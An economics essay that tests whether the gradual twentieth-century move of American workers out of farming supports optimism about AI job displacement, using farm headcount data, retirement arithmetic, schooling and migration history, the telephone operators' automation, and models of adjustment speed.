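# Speed of change: the century-long move out of farming and the possible pace of AI job displacement

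## The argument from speed and what it assumes

Around 1900, about 40 per cent of American workers worked in agriculture, and fewer than 2 per cent do today (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). The people who left farming, and their children, found work in the rest of the economy, and living standards rose a great deal. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to leave workers better off often cite this history as a precedent. Critics often accept the history but argue that it doesn't apply to AI, because farm work shrank over generations, while AI could cause displacement (the loss of a job, or of the demand for a kind of work, because a machine does it) in many occupations within a few years.

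The best-known recent version of that reply is "We Must Act Now", a statement of three short paragraphs that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised and released on 13 July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed it initially, according to the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had close to 2,000 signatories, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* listed people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson also signed, and Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* noted that both used to be prominent AI sceptics.

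The signers write that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this "could" drive a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The ten years refer to the growth of AI's powers, and the signers give no figure for how long the economy or the job market would take to change. Korinek came closer to giving one in the press release. He said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but "AI may give us only a few years".

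Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He heads its work on the economics of transformative AI, according to Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. He therefore works for one of the firms whose progress he is forecasting, and it seems fair to discount his view somewhat for that. He held the view before he took the job, though he already sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council in 2025. In a podcast that his business school, UVA Darden, wrote up, he argued that computers took over routine mental work slowly enough for labour markets to keep up by creating new jobs. He was no longer sure that economists' 200-year-old reassurance about automation still held. One reason, unrelated to speed, was that machines that took over physical work made mental work more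 valuable, whereas AI threatens mental work itself.

Korinek was much less definite about timing. He said nobody knows whether an AI "takeoff" would play out over days or years, or whether it will happen at all. He told Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, that the AI labs were probably "not too wrong" about their public timelines, and he recommended planning for several scenarios. He thinks "a few years" is likely enough to plan around, but he is not predicting a date.

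Much of the criticism of the statement concerned policy. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Noah Smith (2026) explained that he declined because the text names no actions and his signature would have tied him to whatever proposals came later. He also saw no AI job losses in the aggregate employment data. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, disputed the time frame. In the Geekway post *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he took "vastly shorter" to mean years instead of decades, and said he didn't think AI would transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. His own redraft of the statement still allows that the shocks "might come quickly". The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted Smith's essay with comments, had a similar doubt about speed. He wrote that waves of this kind have taken about 30 years each since 1870, and he was not convinced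 that this one would take only 10, though he thought it might.

### The four premises

The signers compare AI with the Industrial Revolution and do not mention farms. To work against the farm precedent, the argument needs four premises:

1. Farm employment fell over generations.
2. That slowness is what made the change bearable.
3. AI will displace workers in many occupations within years.
4. Schooling, moving and job creation cannot speed up to match.

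If all four assumptions hold, the decline of farm work is weak evidence that workers will come through the spread of AI equally well. Someone could accept this conclusion and still expect AI to be good for workers for other reasons.

The claim that farm employment fell over generations would be wrong if most of the people who left farming did so in one or two short bursts. There is some evidence of such a burst. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Farms and Farm Structure*, trace the relative decline of the farm population back to the early nineteenth century, but they also report that more than 15 million people migrated out of the farm sector between 1945 and 1960 alone.

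It is harder to test whether slowness made the change bearable, because slow changes tend to differ from fast ones in other ways too. A slow decline that ruined people anyway would count against the premise, and so would a fast one that did little damage. DeLong gives a possible example of a slow, ruinous decline in the world's hand-textile sector, which came to need far less labour between 1775 and 1850. He calls this a slow-moving crash and fears a fast-moving equivalent from AI.

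David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, defends the premise in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that a transition is "always costly unless it happens quite slowly", because few people can radically change occupation in mid-career. In a slow transition, their children choose a different line of work instead. As an example of damaging fast change, he cites the loss of more than a million American manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition, most of it between 2000 and 2007. Clerical work has also lost millions of jobs, over a few decades, but nobody talks about a "great clerical shock". Autor's explanation is that the jobs were in offices all over the country, so no single town lost its livelihood. Because the clerical decline was both slow and spread out, it is hard to credit slowness alone for the absence of a shock.

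The argument also needs a standard for what counts as "bearable." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that past periods of adjustment to automation caused significant hardship for displaced workers, and that many workers saw strong real wage gains in the longer term. A change can therefore be bearable judged by long-term wages but not by the hardship of the workers it displaces.

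The forecast of displacement within years would be wrong if firms took decades to adopt AI, or if they adopted it quickly and employment in the affected occupations held up. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) places Korinek at the alarmed end of opinion with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades. The premise also requires displacement in many occupations. Autor thinks medical transcription has already almost disappeared, but a few cases like that would not overwhelm a national labour market.

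The argument assumes that schooling, moving and job creation cannot speed up. A country that rapidly expanded all three, with good results, would refute that assumption. The American record so far is discouraging. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that the federal retraining programme under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) is largely unable to make workers more resilient to automation. The researchers studied the programme as it now operates, against the shock of computerisation, and do not apply their finding to retraining in general. If capacity is limited, the speed at which firms automate matters at least as much as the extent, as Levy Yeyati (2026) argues in *Too Fast to Adjust*.

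New occupations also take time to grow. Autor notes that the Census Bureau was unaware of data scientists in 1980 and recognised the occupation only in about 2018; the United States now has a quarter of a million of them. He also sees reasons the adjustment could be easier. AI will probably not hit particular regions as hard as Chinese imports did, so fewer people should have to move, and cheaper simulators could make it easier for adults to learn a trade.

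### Four speeds

People who argue about AI and jobs often confuse four speeds. The first is the growth of capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not any firm uses it for that. The second is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. The third is the rate at which employment in an occupation falls. The fourth is adjustment, which depends on how many displaced workers an economy can retrain, move and rehire in a year (its adjustment capacity). The argument from speed holds only if employment falls faster than workers can adjust, but much of the evidence people cite for it is about capability.

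*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), for example, asked workers with relevant experience to judge AI output on thousands of realistic text-based tasks, and found rapid improvement across the whole range. It expects substantial effects on the labour market if these capabilities are widely adopted, which is far from certain. It treats its projections as an upper bound because they assume that progress continues at its recent pace, and it concludes that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond.

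*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) defines the effective rate of automation as the share of tasks that AI could do multiplied by the level of adoption, which climbs from a low start towards a ceiling. If AI could do 60 per cent of the tasks in some line of work and adoption stood at 10 per cent, AI would be doing 6 per cent of the tasks. Raising the share AI could do to 90 per cent would add 3 percentage points, while raising adoption to 50 per cent instead would add 24.

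Earlier technologies spread slowly. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that although Britain had steam power in the late eighteenth century, the gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that first used steam were a small fraction of the economy. Tawil adds that factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. The decades that steam and electricity gave people, in Korinek's contrast, were largely decades of diffusion, so they should be compared with the time AI takes to diffuse, which rapid progress on tests does not settle. There are signs that AI is spreading faster than steam or electricity did. Autor estimates that at least half of workers use it in their jobs, many without their employer's knowledge. But using a chatbot at work is a much smaller change than rebuilding a firm's operations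 around AI.

Even full adoption need not shrink an occupation. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but Smith points out that their hiring and pay boomed. Tawil gives a stylised case in which adoption does cut jobs. A shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee to watch them, and because shoppers' demand is more or less fixed, the technology creates no new work for the others.

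### Shares and headcounts

The familiar figures for farming, 40 per cent then and under 2 per cent now, are shares of employment. A share can fall even if nobody leaves farming, as long as employment grows faster elsewhere. According to the historical table in USDA's *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*, agriculture's share of the American labour force fell from 49.4 to 31.0 per cent between 1880 and 1910, while the number of people working in it rose from 8.6 million to 11.6 million. The number began to fall only after 1910. A second USDA series has a higher peak, 13.6 million, but begins to fall at the same point. The farm population, which includes children and others who did not work, began its main decline even later. Olmstead and Rhode describe the decline in its size as largely a post-1940 phenomenon.

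The American labour force more than doubled between 1880 and 1910, growing by about 2.6 per cent a year. At that rate, an occupation's share of the labour force can fall by a quarter in little more than a decade even if it loses no jobs. The labour force now grows far more slowly, so a similar fall in share today would mostly have to come from job losses. Forecasts of AI displacement are usually about headcounts, so it is better to compare them with the number of people who actually left farm work in a given decade than with the fall in the farm share.

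### What retirement can absorb

An occupation can also shrink without layoffs, through retirement and reduced hiring, a process called attrition. Suppose that every career in an occupation lasts 40 years, that workers' ages are evenly spread, and that hiring stops. One-fortieth of the original workforce, or 2.5 per cent, then retires each year, so the occupation loses a quarter of its workers in ten years and half in twenty.

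Now suppose that demand for the work halves in five years. Over that time, 12.5 per cent of the original workforce retires. Another 37.5 per cent, or three out of every four people who go, must leave in some other way. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds, with every figure as a percentage of the original workforce.

| Time taken to halve the occupation | Retire | Must leave some other way | Other departures per year |
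|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 25% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 12.5% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 years | 5% | 45% | 22.5% |

The total in the third column levels off because it can never exceed half the workforce, but the yearly flow in the last column keeps climbing. The strain on adjustment capacity comes from this yearly flow rather than the total.

The slow path also harms some people, because a hiring freeze protects workers already in the occupation by shutting out those who would have entered it. Each year in the example, young people equal to 2.5 per cent of the original workforce have to find a different career.

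The example leaves out several factors. Employers rarely stop hiring altogether, and any hiring slows the decline. An occupation full of people in their twenties would lose workers more slowly than one full of people near retirement. The largest omission is that workers also move to other occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts these moves, along with exits from the labour force, as separations from an occupation, and in declining occupations some of those separations create no opening. Such moves are common. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 69 per cent of people who switched jobs between 2022 and 2024 also changed occupational category.

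An occupation can shrink faster without layoffs if some of its workers transfer to other occupations. If 5 per cent of the remaining workers transferred each year, on top of retirements, the workforce would fall by about a third in five years. Halving it in that time without layoffs would require an annual transfer rate of between 10 and 11 per cent. Some occupations may well reach that rate in normal times. But transfers depend on other occupations hiring, and if AI cut demand for workers in many of them at once, fewer people would be able to transfer.

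## How Americans left farming, and how long it took

Farming's share of American employment fell fairly steadily for ninety years, but most of the drop in the number of farm workers came between 1950 and 1970. Deming and colleagues, working from census records, found that the share fell from just over 40 per cent in 1880 to about 3 per cent in 1970, or roughly 4 percentage points a decade. It fell by nearly 8 points between 1880 and 1900, so by their count the familiar figure of 40 per cent fits 1880 better than 1900.

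They also put the decline at 20 to 25 per cent of the remaining share per decade, but that rate can't have held throughout if the share also fell by 4 points every decade. Four points is a tenth of a 40 per cent share but half of an 8 per cent share. So a decline that looks steady on a chart speeds up for the people still in the occupation. David Deming's newsletter essay *What steam power and generative AI have in common* puts the share at 20 per cent in 1930 and 6 per cent in 1960. Together, the figures imply that farming lost about 13 per cent of its remaining share per decade before 1930 and about a third per decade from 1930 to 1960.

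The acceleration is clearer in headcounts. The table uses the USDA series that peaks at 13.6 million and counts farmers, working family members and hired hands. The last column compares each fall with 25 per cent, the largest fall that retirement could produce in ten years in the earlier example.

| Decade | Farm workers at start | Farm workers at end | Fall | Over 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1920 | 13.6 million | 13.4 million | 1% | No |
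| 1920–1930 | 13.4 million | 12.5 million | 7% | No |
| 1930–1940 | 12.5 million | 11.0 million | 12% | No |
| 1940–1950 | 11.0 million | 9.9 million | 10% | No |
| 1950–1960 | 9.9 million | 7.1 million | 29% | Yes |
| 1960–1970 | 7.1 million | 4.5 million | 36% | Yes |

American farms lost 9 million workers after 1910, 5.4 million of them in the 1950s and 1960s. If workers' ages were evenly spread and no young people started farm work, about 400,000 people in the 1950s and nearly 800,000 in the 1960s must have left without retiring. The real numbers were probably higher because young people kept joining, although farmers were also older than this estimate assumes, so more of them would have retired. Census counts of people whose main occupation was farming fell even faster, by around 40 per cent in each decade.

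The first premise, that farm employment fell over generations, is right about farming's share of employment but needs correcting for the number of farm workers, which at its fastest halved in a little under twenty years. That is much faster than the usual picture of a century-long decline, but about a quarter of the speed of an occupation that halves in five years.

### The wait for the tractor

The technology behind the decline long predated it. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and inventors had steam engines for ploughing by the 1830s. In 1920, American farms still kept more than 25 million horses and mules, about four per farm.

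Deming attributes the delay to cost and reliability. Early steam ploughs and threshers weighed over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost far more than a small farmer could pay. A farmer who bought one still had to keep horses to pull the thresher or the reaper. The machines paid for themselves only once they could replace the animals entirely.

The petrol engine made light, affordable tractors possible. In 1917 Henry Ford brought out the Fordson, which weighed a few thousand pounds and cost under $1,000. Annual production rose from about 6,000 in 1918 to 99,000 in 1926. Manufacturers then spent two decades on improvements such as rubber tyres and power lifts, and settled on a standard design in the late 1930s. Between 1930 and 1960 the number of horses and mules fell from nearly 20 million to under 3 million, the number of farms halved, and output per hour of farm labour quadrupled.

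Higher output per worker need not have reduced the number of farm jobs if people had bought four times as much food. But Deming and colleagues point out that people need only so much food and spend a smaller share of their income on it as they grow richer.

Farm workers had about 35 years to adjust, from the arrival of the Fordson tractor in 1917 to the steep job losses of the 1950s. That was long enough for the children of 1917 to grow up and choose other work. The two centuries after Newcomen's steam engine shouldn't be counted as time to adjust, because steam threatened few farm jobs for most of that period.

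### High schools

Many of those children had more schooling than their parents. Public secondary schooling spread across the United States from about 1910 to 1940, in what is known as the high-school movement. The economic historians Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz report in *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* that enrolment rose from 18 to 71 per cent of youths over those thirty years, and the graduation rate from 9 to 51 per cent.

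Local taxpayers paid for most schooling. *Human Capital and Social Capital* (Goldin and Katz, 1999) reports that the states and the federal government together supplied only 16 per cent of school spending in 1925. High schools were a heavy expense for the country's school districts, which numbered about 130,000 in 1932, because four years of high school cost as much per pupil as the eight years before. Goldin and Katz interpret the taxes as a loan between generations, in which older residents paid for other people's children, who would later pay for the children after them.

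New England had the highest high school graduation rates in 1910, but the Pacific and prairie states soon overtook it. By 1926 more than 40 per cent of youths in those states were graduating from high school, against 26 per cent nationally. The prairie states had rich farmland, which was easy to tax to fund schools. Iowa had 140 secondary schools in 1890 and 805 in 1914. A 1913 law required Iowa districts without a high school to pay for their children to attend one elsewhere, which gave them a good reason to build their own.

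The South lagged in schooling throughout. In 1914 high-school enrolment was about 14 per cent in the South Atlantic states and 35 per cent in New England. Black southerners had the least schooling, but white southerners were also below the national average.

In Iowa in 1915, each year of high school was associated with about 12 per cent higher earnings for young men in non-farm jobs, and slightly more for young unmarried women. Goldin and Katz (1999), in *Education and Income in the Early 20th Century*, report that extra schooling also brought substantial returns within agriculture, at a time when running a farm increasingly required some chemistry and accounting. They acknowledge that such comparisons don't easily establish cause, and children of educated white-collar parents were much more likely to attend. Still, farm families had a strong reason to want the schooling, because most farmers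 knew that only one child could stay on the land, and education was the best way to prepare the others to leave.

The timing of high school education mattered as much as the amount. Someone who graduated at 18 in 1930 was 38 in 1950, when the steepest losses of farm jobs began. By then, high schools had already educated a large part of the workforce, though nobody had built them in response to the tractor.

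A country could move out of farming without mass secondary schooling. In the late 1930s, only about 4 per cent of British 17-year-olds were in school, according to Goldin and Katz's comparison of Britain with the United States, which Acemoglu and Autor (2012) repeat in *What Does Human Capital Do?* Britain had moved most of its workers out of farming long before then. High schools probably helped young Americans get better jobs when they left farming, but they can't be the whole reason so many left.

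### Parents who left and children who never started

A farm workforce can shrink because farmers change jobs or because fewer young people become farmers. Economists separate the two by following cohorts, people born in the same years, from one census to the next. If 30 per cent of a cohort farms at age 25 and 20 per cent at age 45, some of its members have left farming. If only 20 per cent of the next cohort farms at age 25, the farm share will fall as older people retire, even if nobody changes jobs.

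In American censuses from 1870 to 2010, about 71 per cent of the movement out of agriculture came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. The rest came from movement within cohorts, and the young probably did much of that too. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017) found that, across 47 countries, half of the movement between sectors within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by 40.

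These figures support David Autor's argument that slow transitions do less harm because the next generation takes up different work. But an average over 140 years includes many decades in which the farm workforce barely shrank. It doesn't show that new cohorts accounted for as much of the decline in the 1950s and 1960s, when retirement alone could not have reduced the workforce so quickly.

The division also varies by country. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, studied men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries, most of them poor or middle-income. On average, new cohorts accounted for 56 per cent of the decline in farm employment. In Indonesia they accounted for nearly all of it, while in Brazil many people left farming mid-career. Large numbers of workers can therefore leave farming mid-career, though the comparison doesn't show how much the move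 harmed the Brazilians who made it.

Older workers may stay in farming because moving is hard for them, which would widen the gap between cohorts beyond what differences in skill explain. When Porzio and colleagues allowed for age, the contribution of new cohorts fell to 38 per cent. They attribute that 38 per cent mainly to human capital (schooling and other acquired skills), and their evidence for a causal link is fairly good. Fewer members of a cohort later farmed if a school reform or political upheaval had raised their schooling, and more did if a war had disrupted it, as in Mozambique.

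In their model, when educated young people avoid farming, farm labour becomes scarcer and better paid, which keeps some others on the land. After allowing for this, they estimate that the growth of human capital explains about a fifth of the decline and that changes in the demand for farm labour explain the rest.

### Moving to the jobs

Leaving farming usually meant leaving home, because most other jobs were in towns and cities. The farm population fell from about 30.5 million in 1940 to under 10 million in 1970. Schooling led some people to leave earlier. Rural teenagers went to live with relatives in town to attend high school, and some families moved when their eldest child finished the local common school.

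The longest moves were from the South to the North and West. About six million Black southerners made this move between 1910 and 1970, and even more white southerners left. Factories in northern cities needed workers during both world wars, when immigration from Europe was low or the armed forces had taken many of the men.

The move off farms stopped when city jobs disappeared. The farm population rose from about 30.5 million in 1930 to 32.4 million in 1933, as people who had lost work in the cities returned to farms and young people who would have left stayed. Farming needed no more labour than before, but families on farms could at least feed themselves.

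### Slow exit in the interwar years

The interwar farm crisis is a serious problem for the second premise, that slowness made the change bearable. Farm prices fell by about two-fifths between 1920 and 1921, when wartime demand ended, and many farmers had borrowed heavily to buy land at wartime prices. Prices fell again, by more than half, between 1929 and 1932. Farmers lost their land and rural banks failed. Yet the number of farm workers fell by only 7 per cent in the 1920s and 12 per cent in the 1930s, declines that retirements could easily account for.

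The economist Joseph Stiglitz and co-authors including Domenico Delli Gatti have argued that the slow exit from farming helped deepen the Depression. In their account, farm productivity grew faster than demand for food, so prices and farm incomes fell. Farmers who wanted to leave couldn't afford to move or retrain because their land and houses had lost value. Farmers also bought fewer manufactured goods, which cost factory workers their jobs and left even fewer jobs for farmers to move to. Wartime spending ended this cycle by creating factory jobs and paying for people to move and train.

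Most explanations of the Depression put more weight on bank failures and the shrinking money supply than on trapped farmers, and the loss of foreign markets also hurt farmers. But farmers could have been trapped without deepening the slump, and a faster move into decent jobs would have been better for them than a slow one.

A defender of the second premise could reply that only employment changed slowly, while incomes collapsed within two or three years and left nobody time to adjust. That is fair, so the crisis can't prove that slow change is harmful. But it does show that a slow decline in employment is poor evidence that the change was easy on workers, especially when there is little work elsewhere.

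### Cotton

Southern sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields for part of the crop, left farming under harder conditions than most. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to grow less cotton, and many of them evicted tenants they no longer needed. Mechanical cotton pickers arrived in large numbers after the Second World War. The census counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in 1930, 347,000 in 1950 and 121,000 in 1959. The 65 per cent fall between 1950 and 1959 was far larger than retirement could explain.

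This displacement was fast and happened during a national boom. Migrants to northern cities generally earned more than they had in the cotton fields, but the boom's strong demand for labour did much less for people who lacked the schooling for the new jobs or whom employers would not hire. Many of the displaced had grown up where high schools were scarcest. Black sharecroppers also faced employers and unions that kept them out of better jobs, in the North as well as the South.

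It is also unclear how much of the decline the machine caused. In 1986, Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed most of the fall in hand picking to rising wages outside farming. On their account, workers left for better pay and planters bought machines to replace them. If so, the decline was fast partly because workers had good opportunities elsewhere, though some families were evicted before they had found any.

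### Fast change in good times

The years from 1940 to 1970 are the strongest evidence against the second premise. Deming and colleagues compare periods with a measure of occupational churn. They sort jobs into 20 groups and add up the size of the change in each group's share of employment over a decade, whether it rose or fell. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, adding 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn. The measure counts each shift twice, because every loss in one group's share is a gain in another's.

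By this measure, the three decades after 1940 were the most turbulent since the series began in 1880. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points. Transport's share fell from 15 to 8 per cent as cars replaced railways, while professional and office work grew quickly. Most workers also did very well. Unemployment was low for most of the period, and the real income of the typical family roughly doubled between the late 1940s and the early 1970s.

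Churn has been much lower since then, and the period from 1990 to 2017 had the lowest level on record. That period includes the manufacturing losses to Chinese competition, but churn adds up national shares, so it doesn't show damage concentrated in particular towns. It also doesn't distinguish between a 50-year-old farmer who takes a factory job and a farmer who retires while someone else's daughter becomes a typist.

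Even with those limits, demand for labour elsewhere seems to have mattered more than how fast farm jobs disappeared. The farm workforce shrank about three times as fast in the 1960s as in the 1930s, but leaving was easier in the 1960s because other employers were hiring.

High wages in factories and offices drew people off farms, so strong demand for labour was one cause of the fast exit as well as the reason it went fairly well. The exit therefore doesn't show that losing jobs equally fast to a new technology would be harmless if other employers were cutting back. American farming came closest to that situation in the early 1930s, when people who wanted to leave mostly stayed where they were.

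## When a faster change does more harm

Farm workers left fastest when other employers were hiring, so economists can't use the history of farming to isolate the effect of speed. In a model, they can fix how much work machines eventually take over and vary only how long that takes. Several have done this for AI and found that a faster change does more harm, but how much more depends heavily on what they assume about displaced workers.

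### The queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati, an economist in Buenos Aires, divides jobs into routine ones, which AI will eventually take over, and the rest, which it won't. Routine jobs make up a share *i* of the total. Adoption follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, so it starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point and slows near the end. If *a* is the fraction of routine work already automated and *k* is the speed of adoption, *a* grows by *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*) per year. AI therefore displaces *i* × *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*) of the workforce per year. Since *a* × (1 − *a*) is never more than a quarter, displacement peaks at *i* × *k* ÷ 4.

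Suppose AI eventually takes over 30 per cent of jobs. With a growth rate of k = 0.1, adoption takes about 44 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, and at the peak 0.75 per cent of the workforce loses its jobs each year. With k = 0.5, this takes about 9 years and the peak is 3.75 per cent a year. For comparison, American farming lost about 280,000 workers a year in the 1950s, roughly 0.4 per cent of the labour force.

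Displaced workers in the model retrain and look for non-routine jobs. Each year some find one, while others give up and leave the labour force for good. Workers are more likely to give up when many others are being newly displaced and when pay in the remaining jobs falls, and fast adoption makes both problems worse.

Levy Yeyati ran the model at two speeds. In both runs, AI replaces 35 per cent of jobs, and about a fifth of the workers in retraining find new work each year.

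| | Slow (k = 0.15) | Fast (k = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement per year | 1.3% | 8.75% |
| People still in the labour force at the end | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Final pay in non-routine jobs, compared with the start | 80% | 85% |

About one in five displaced workers gives up when the change is slow, and more than two in five when it is fast. Pay ends up higher after the fast change because fewer people complete retraining and compete for the remaining jobs. Someone who looked only at wages could therefore conclude that the faster change did less harm.

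The result depends on how people respond to the queue. Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as limited, but in his model each person's yearly chance of success stays the same however many others are waiting. If people also gave up at a constant rate, the speed of adoption would not affect how many gave up in the end. With 20 per cent finding work and 5 per cent giving up each year, one displaced worker in five would eventually give up whether adoption took five years or fifty. Faster adoption does lasting damage in the model only because crowding and low pay discourage people. That seems plausible, and he set the strength of the response to pay in line with what happened in American areas that lost work to Chinese imports. But those losses were concentrated in particular places, which they hit hard, so they are an uncertain guide to a nationwide change.

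He also assumes that the end point is the same at any speed, that retraining capacity doesn't respond to need, and that nobody who gives up ever comes back. His wage calculation leaves out the extra output from AI, which would raise demand for the remaining workers. He acknowledges that this overstates the harm.

When he weighs the benefits of earlier automation against these harms, the best speed is k = 0.36, which means adoption takes about 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. This result depends on counting a person who gives up for good as five times as harmful an outcome as an unemployed one. He argues that firms will adopt faster than is best because they don't bear the harm of the longer queue, and he illustrates this with k = 0.90. But he estimates from surveys that the real speed of AI adoption is between 0.3 and 0.6. By his figures, AI could be spreading at about the best speed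 or somewhat too fast.

### Job losses before job creation

A fast change can also do harm when nobody needs to retrain. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an economy in which workers are interchangeable. In the model, a firm that gets better AI can cut paid hours immediately, because it already has a product and customers. Selling more takes longer, and new firms need time to develop products before they hire many people. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models.

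If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2 per cent. In both cases, hours after 15 years are about 0.3 per cent higher than they would have been without the improvement. The slow growth of existing firms causes nearly all of the initial loss. If those firms could expand instantly, the sudden improvement would cut hours by less than 0.1 per cent.

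Job losses also seem to have come first in the early computing era. Esposito and Zhang compared American industries by their exposure to automation, which they measured using patents. By 1982, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with job losses at older firms equal to about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment. Newer firms had offset less than 1 per cent. They seem to have offset more of the loss by 1998, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

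Investment can lag behind automation too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it crowd into the tasks that only humans can do, which pushes wages down. As firms build more machines, human labour becomes scarce again and wages rise. With the parameters they chose, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 9 per cent a year. Beyond that, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 per cent a year wages collapse.

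Those thresholds are probably too high for a real economy. The upper one, 18 per cent a year, equals the rate at which capital can grow in the model in the long run. No rich country's capital stock grows nearly that fast. With slower investment, wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation.

In one simulation, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves many harder ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. But if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse whatever the pace of automation, though a slower pace would give workers more time.

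### The telephone operators

Telephone operating is one of the few large occupations that a machine eliminated quickly. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was among the most common jobs for young American women. The telephone company AT&T then introduced equipment that let callers dial for themselves. Except in the largest cities, AT&T usually switched everyone in a city over at once.

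*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had begun switching to dial telephones by 1940. When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of working women that age had been operators, but turnover was high, so the change may have closed off an entry-level job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of some cohorts.

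Feigenbaum and Gross traced what happened to the operators themselves by linking each woman's census records ten years apart. Surnames often changed at marriage, so they used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to match the records. They then compared operators in the cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age, family situation and neighbourhood.

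Ten years later, the operators whose cities had switched were less likely to have a job. Those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations, and older women were especially likely to have left the workforce. AT&T had talked about retraining its operators, but one of the researchers writes in Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* that very few later had other jobs in the telephone industry.

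The next cohorts of young women did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women had been before the switch, and there is no sign that their wages fell. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, often in industries that hadn't employed such workers before. The main exceptions were cities dominated by manufacturing and places where the Depression had left little demand for labour. Other jobs there didn't make up for the lost ones.

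So a local economy can recover from a sudden loss of jobs while the people who held those jobs remain worse off. It is harder to tell how much of the harm came from speed, because no group of similar cities phased out its telephone operators gradually. The change was also slow nationally. Inventors had mechanical switching in the 1880s, and AT&T took nearly a century to automate its network, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). At any one time, most other employers of young women across the country were operating as normal.

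### Skills that don't transfer

Young women could become secretaries fairly easily because the work needed skills similar to those used in telephone operating. Changing jobs is harder when the growing occupations need very different skills from the ones workers have, a problem economists call skill specificity.

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, used census data on American men to compare two periods. From 1900 to 1940, electricity and the assembly line raised demand for manufacturing work. Men over 30 moved into the growing occupations nearly as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 per cent larger. From 1980 to 2019, computers raised demand for workers such as scientists and managers. Younger men's response was 124 per cent larger than older men's, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Pay in the computer-intensive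 occupations rose in the 1980s, but their share of employment didn't grow until after 2000, when enough young people had entered them.

The researchers attribute the difference to skills. They scored each occupation by how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involved. The computer-intensive occupations of 1980 were unusually different from other jobs, while the manufacturing occupations of 1900 were no more distinctive than the rest. The scores for 1900 are rough because the researchers had to use modern job descriptions, as detailed ones from that time don't exist. The researchers doubt that older workers found it easier to change jobs in general in 1900, because a move into manufacturing then often meant a costly move from the countryside to a city.

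How easily workers' skills transfer to other work may matter as much as the speed of change. Computers spread over decades, which gave older men plenty of time to switch, yet hardly any moved into growing occupations. A slower change would have helped them mainly by letting them reach retirement, and it would have delayed the benefits for everyone else. In the researchers' model, making it easier for older workers to change occupation cuts the cost of a slow transition by a third.

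### How many other jobs AI leaves open

Tractors couldn't do factory or office work, so people leaving farms could move into those sectors. AI can do parts of many office jobs at once, so when a bookkeeper loses her job, the work she could most easily switch to may be shrinking too.

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, tried to measure this problem by using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to classify 19,200 work tasks by whether AI could do them. It classified about a third as feasible for AI, and these were concentrated in occupations that need similar cognitive skills. Today's models could do more of the tasks.

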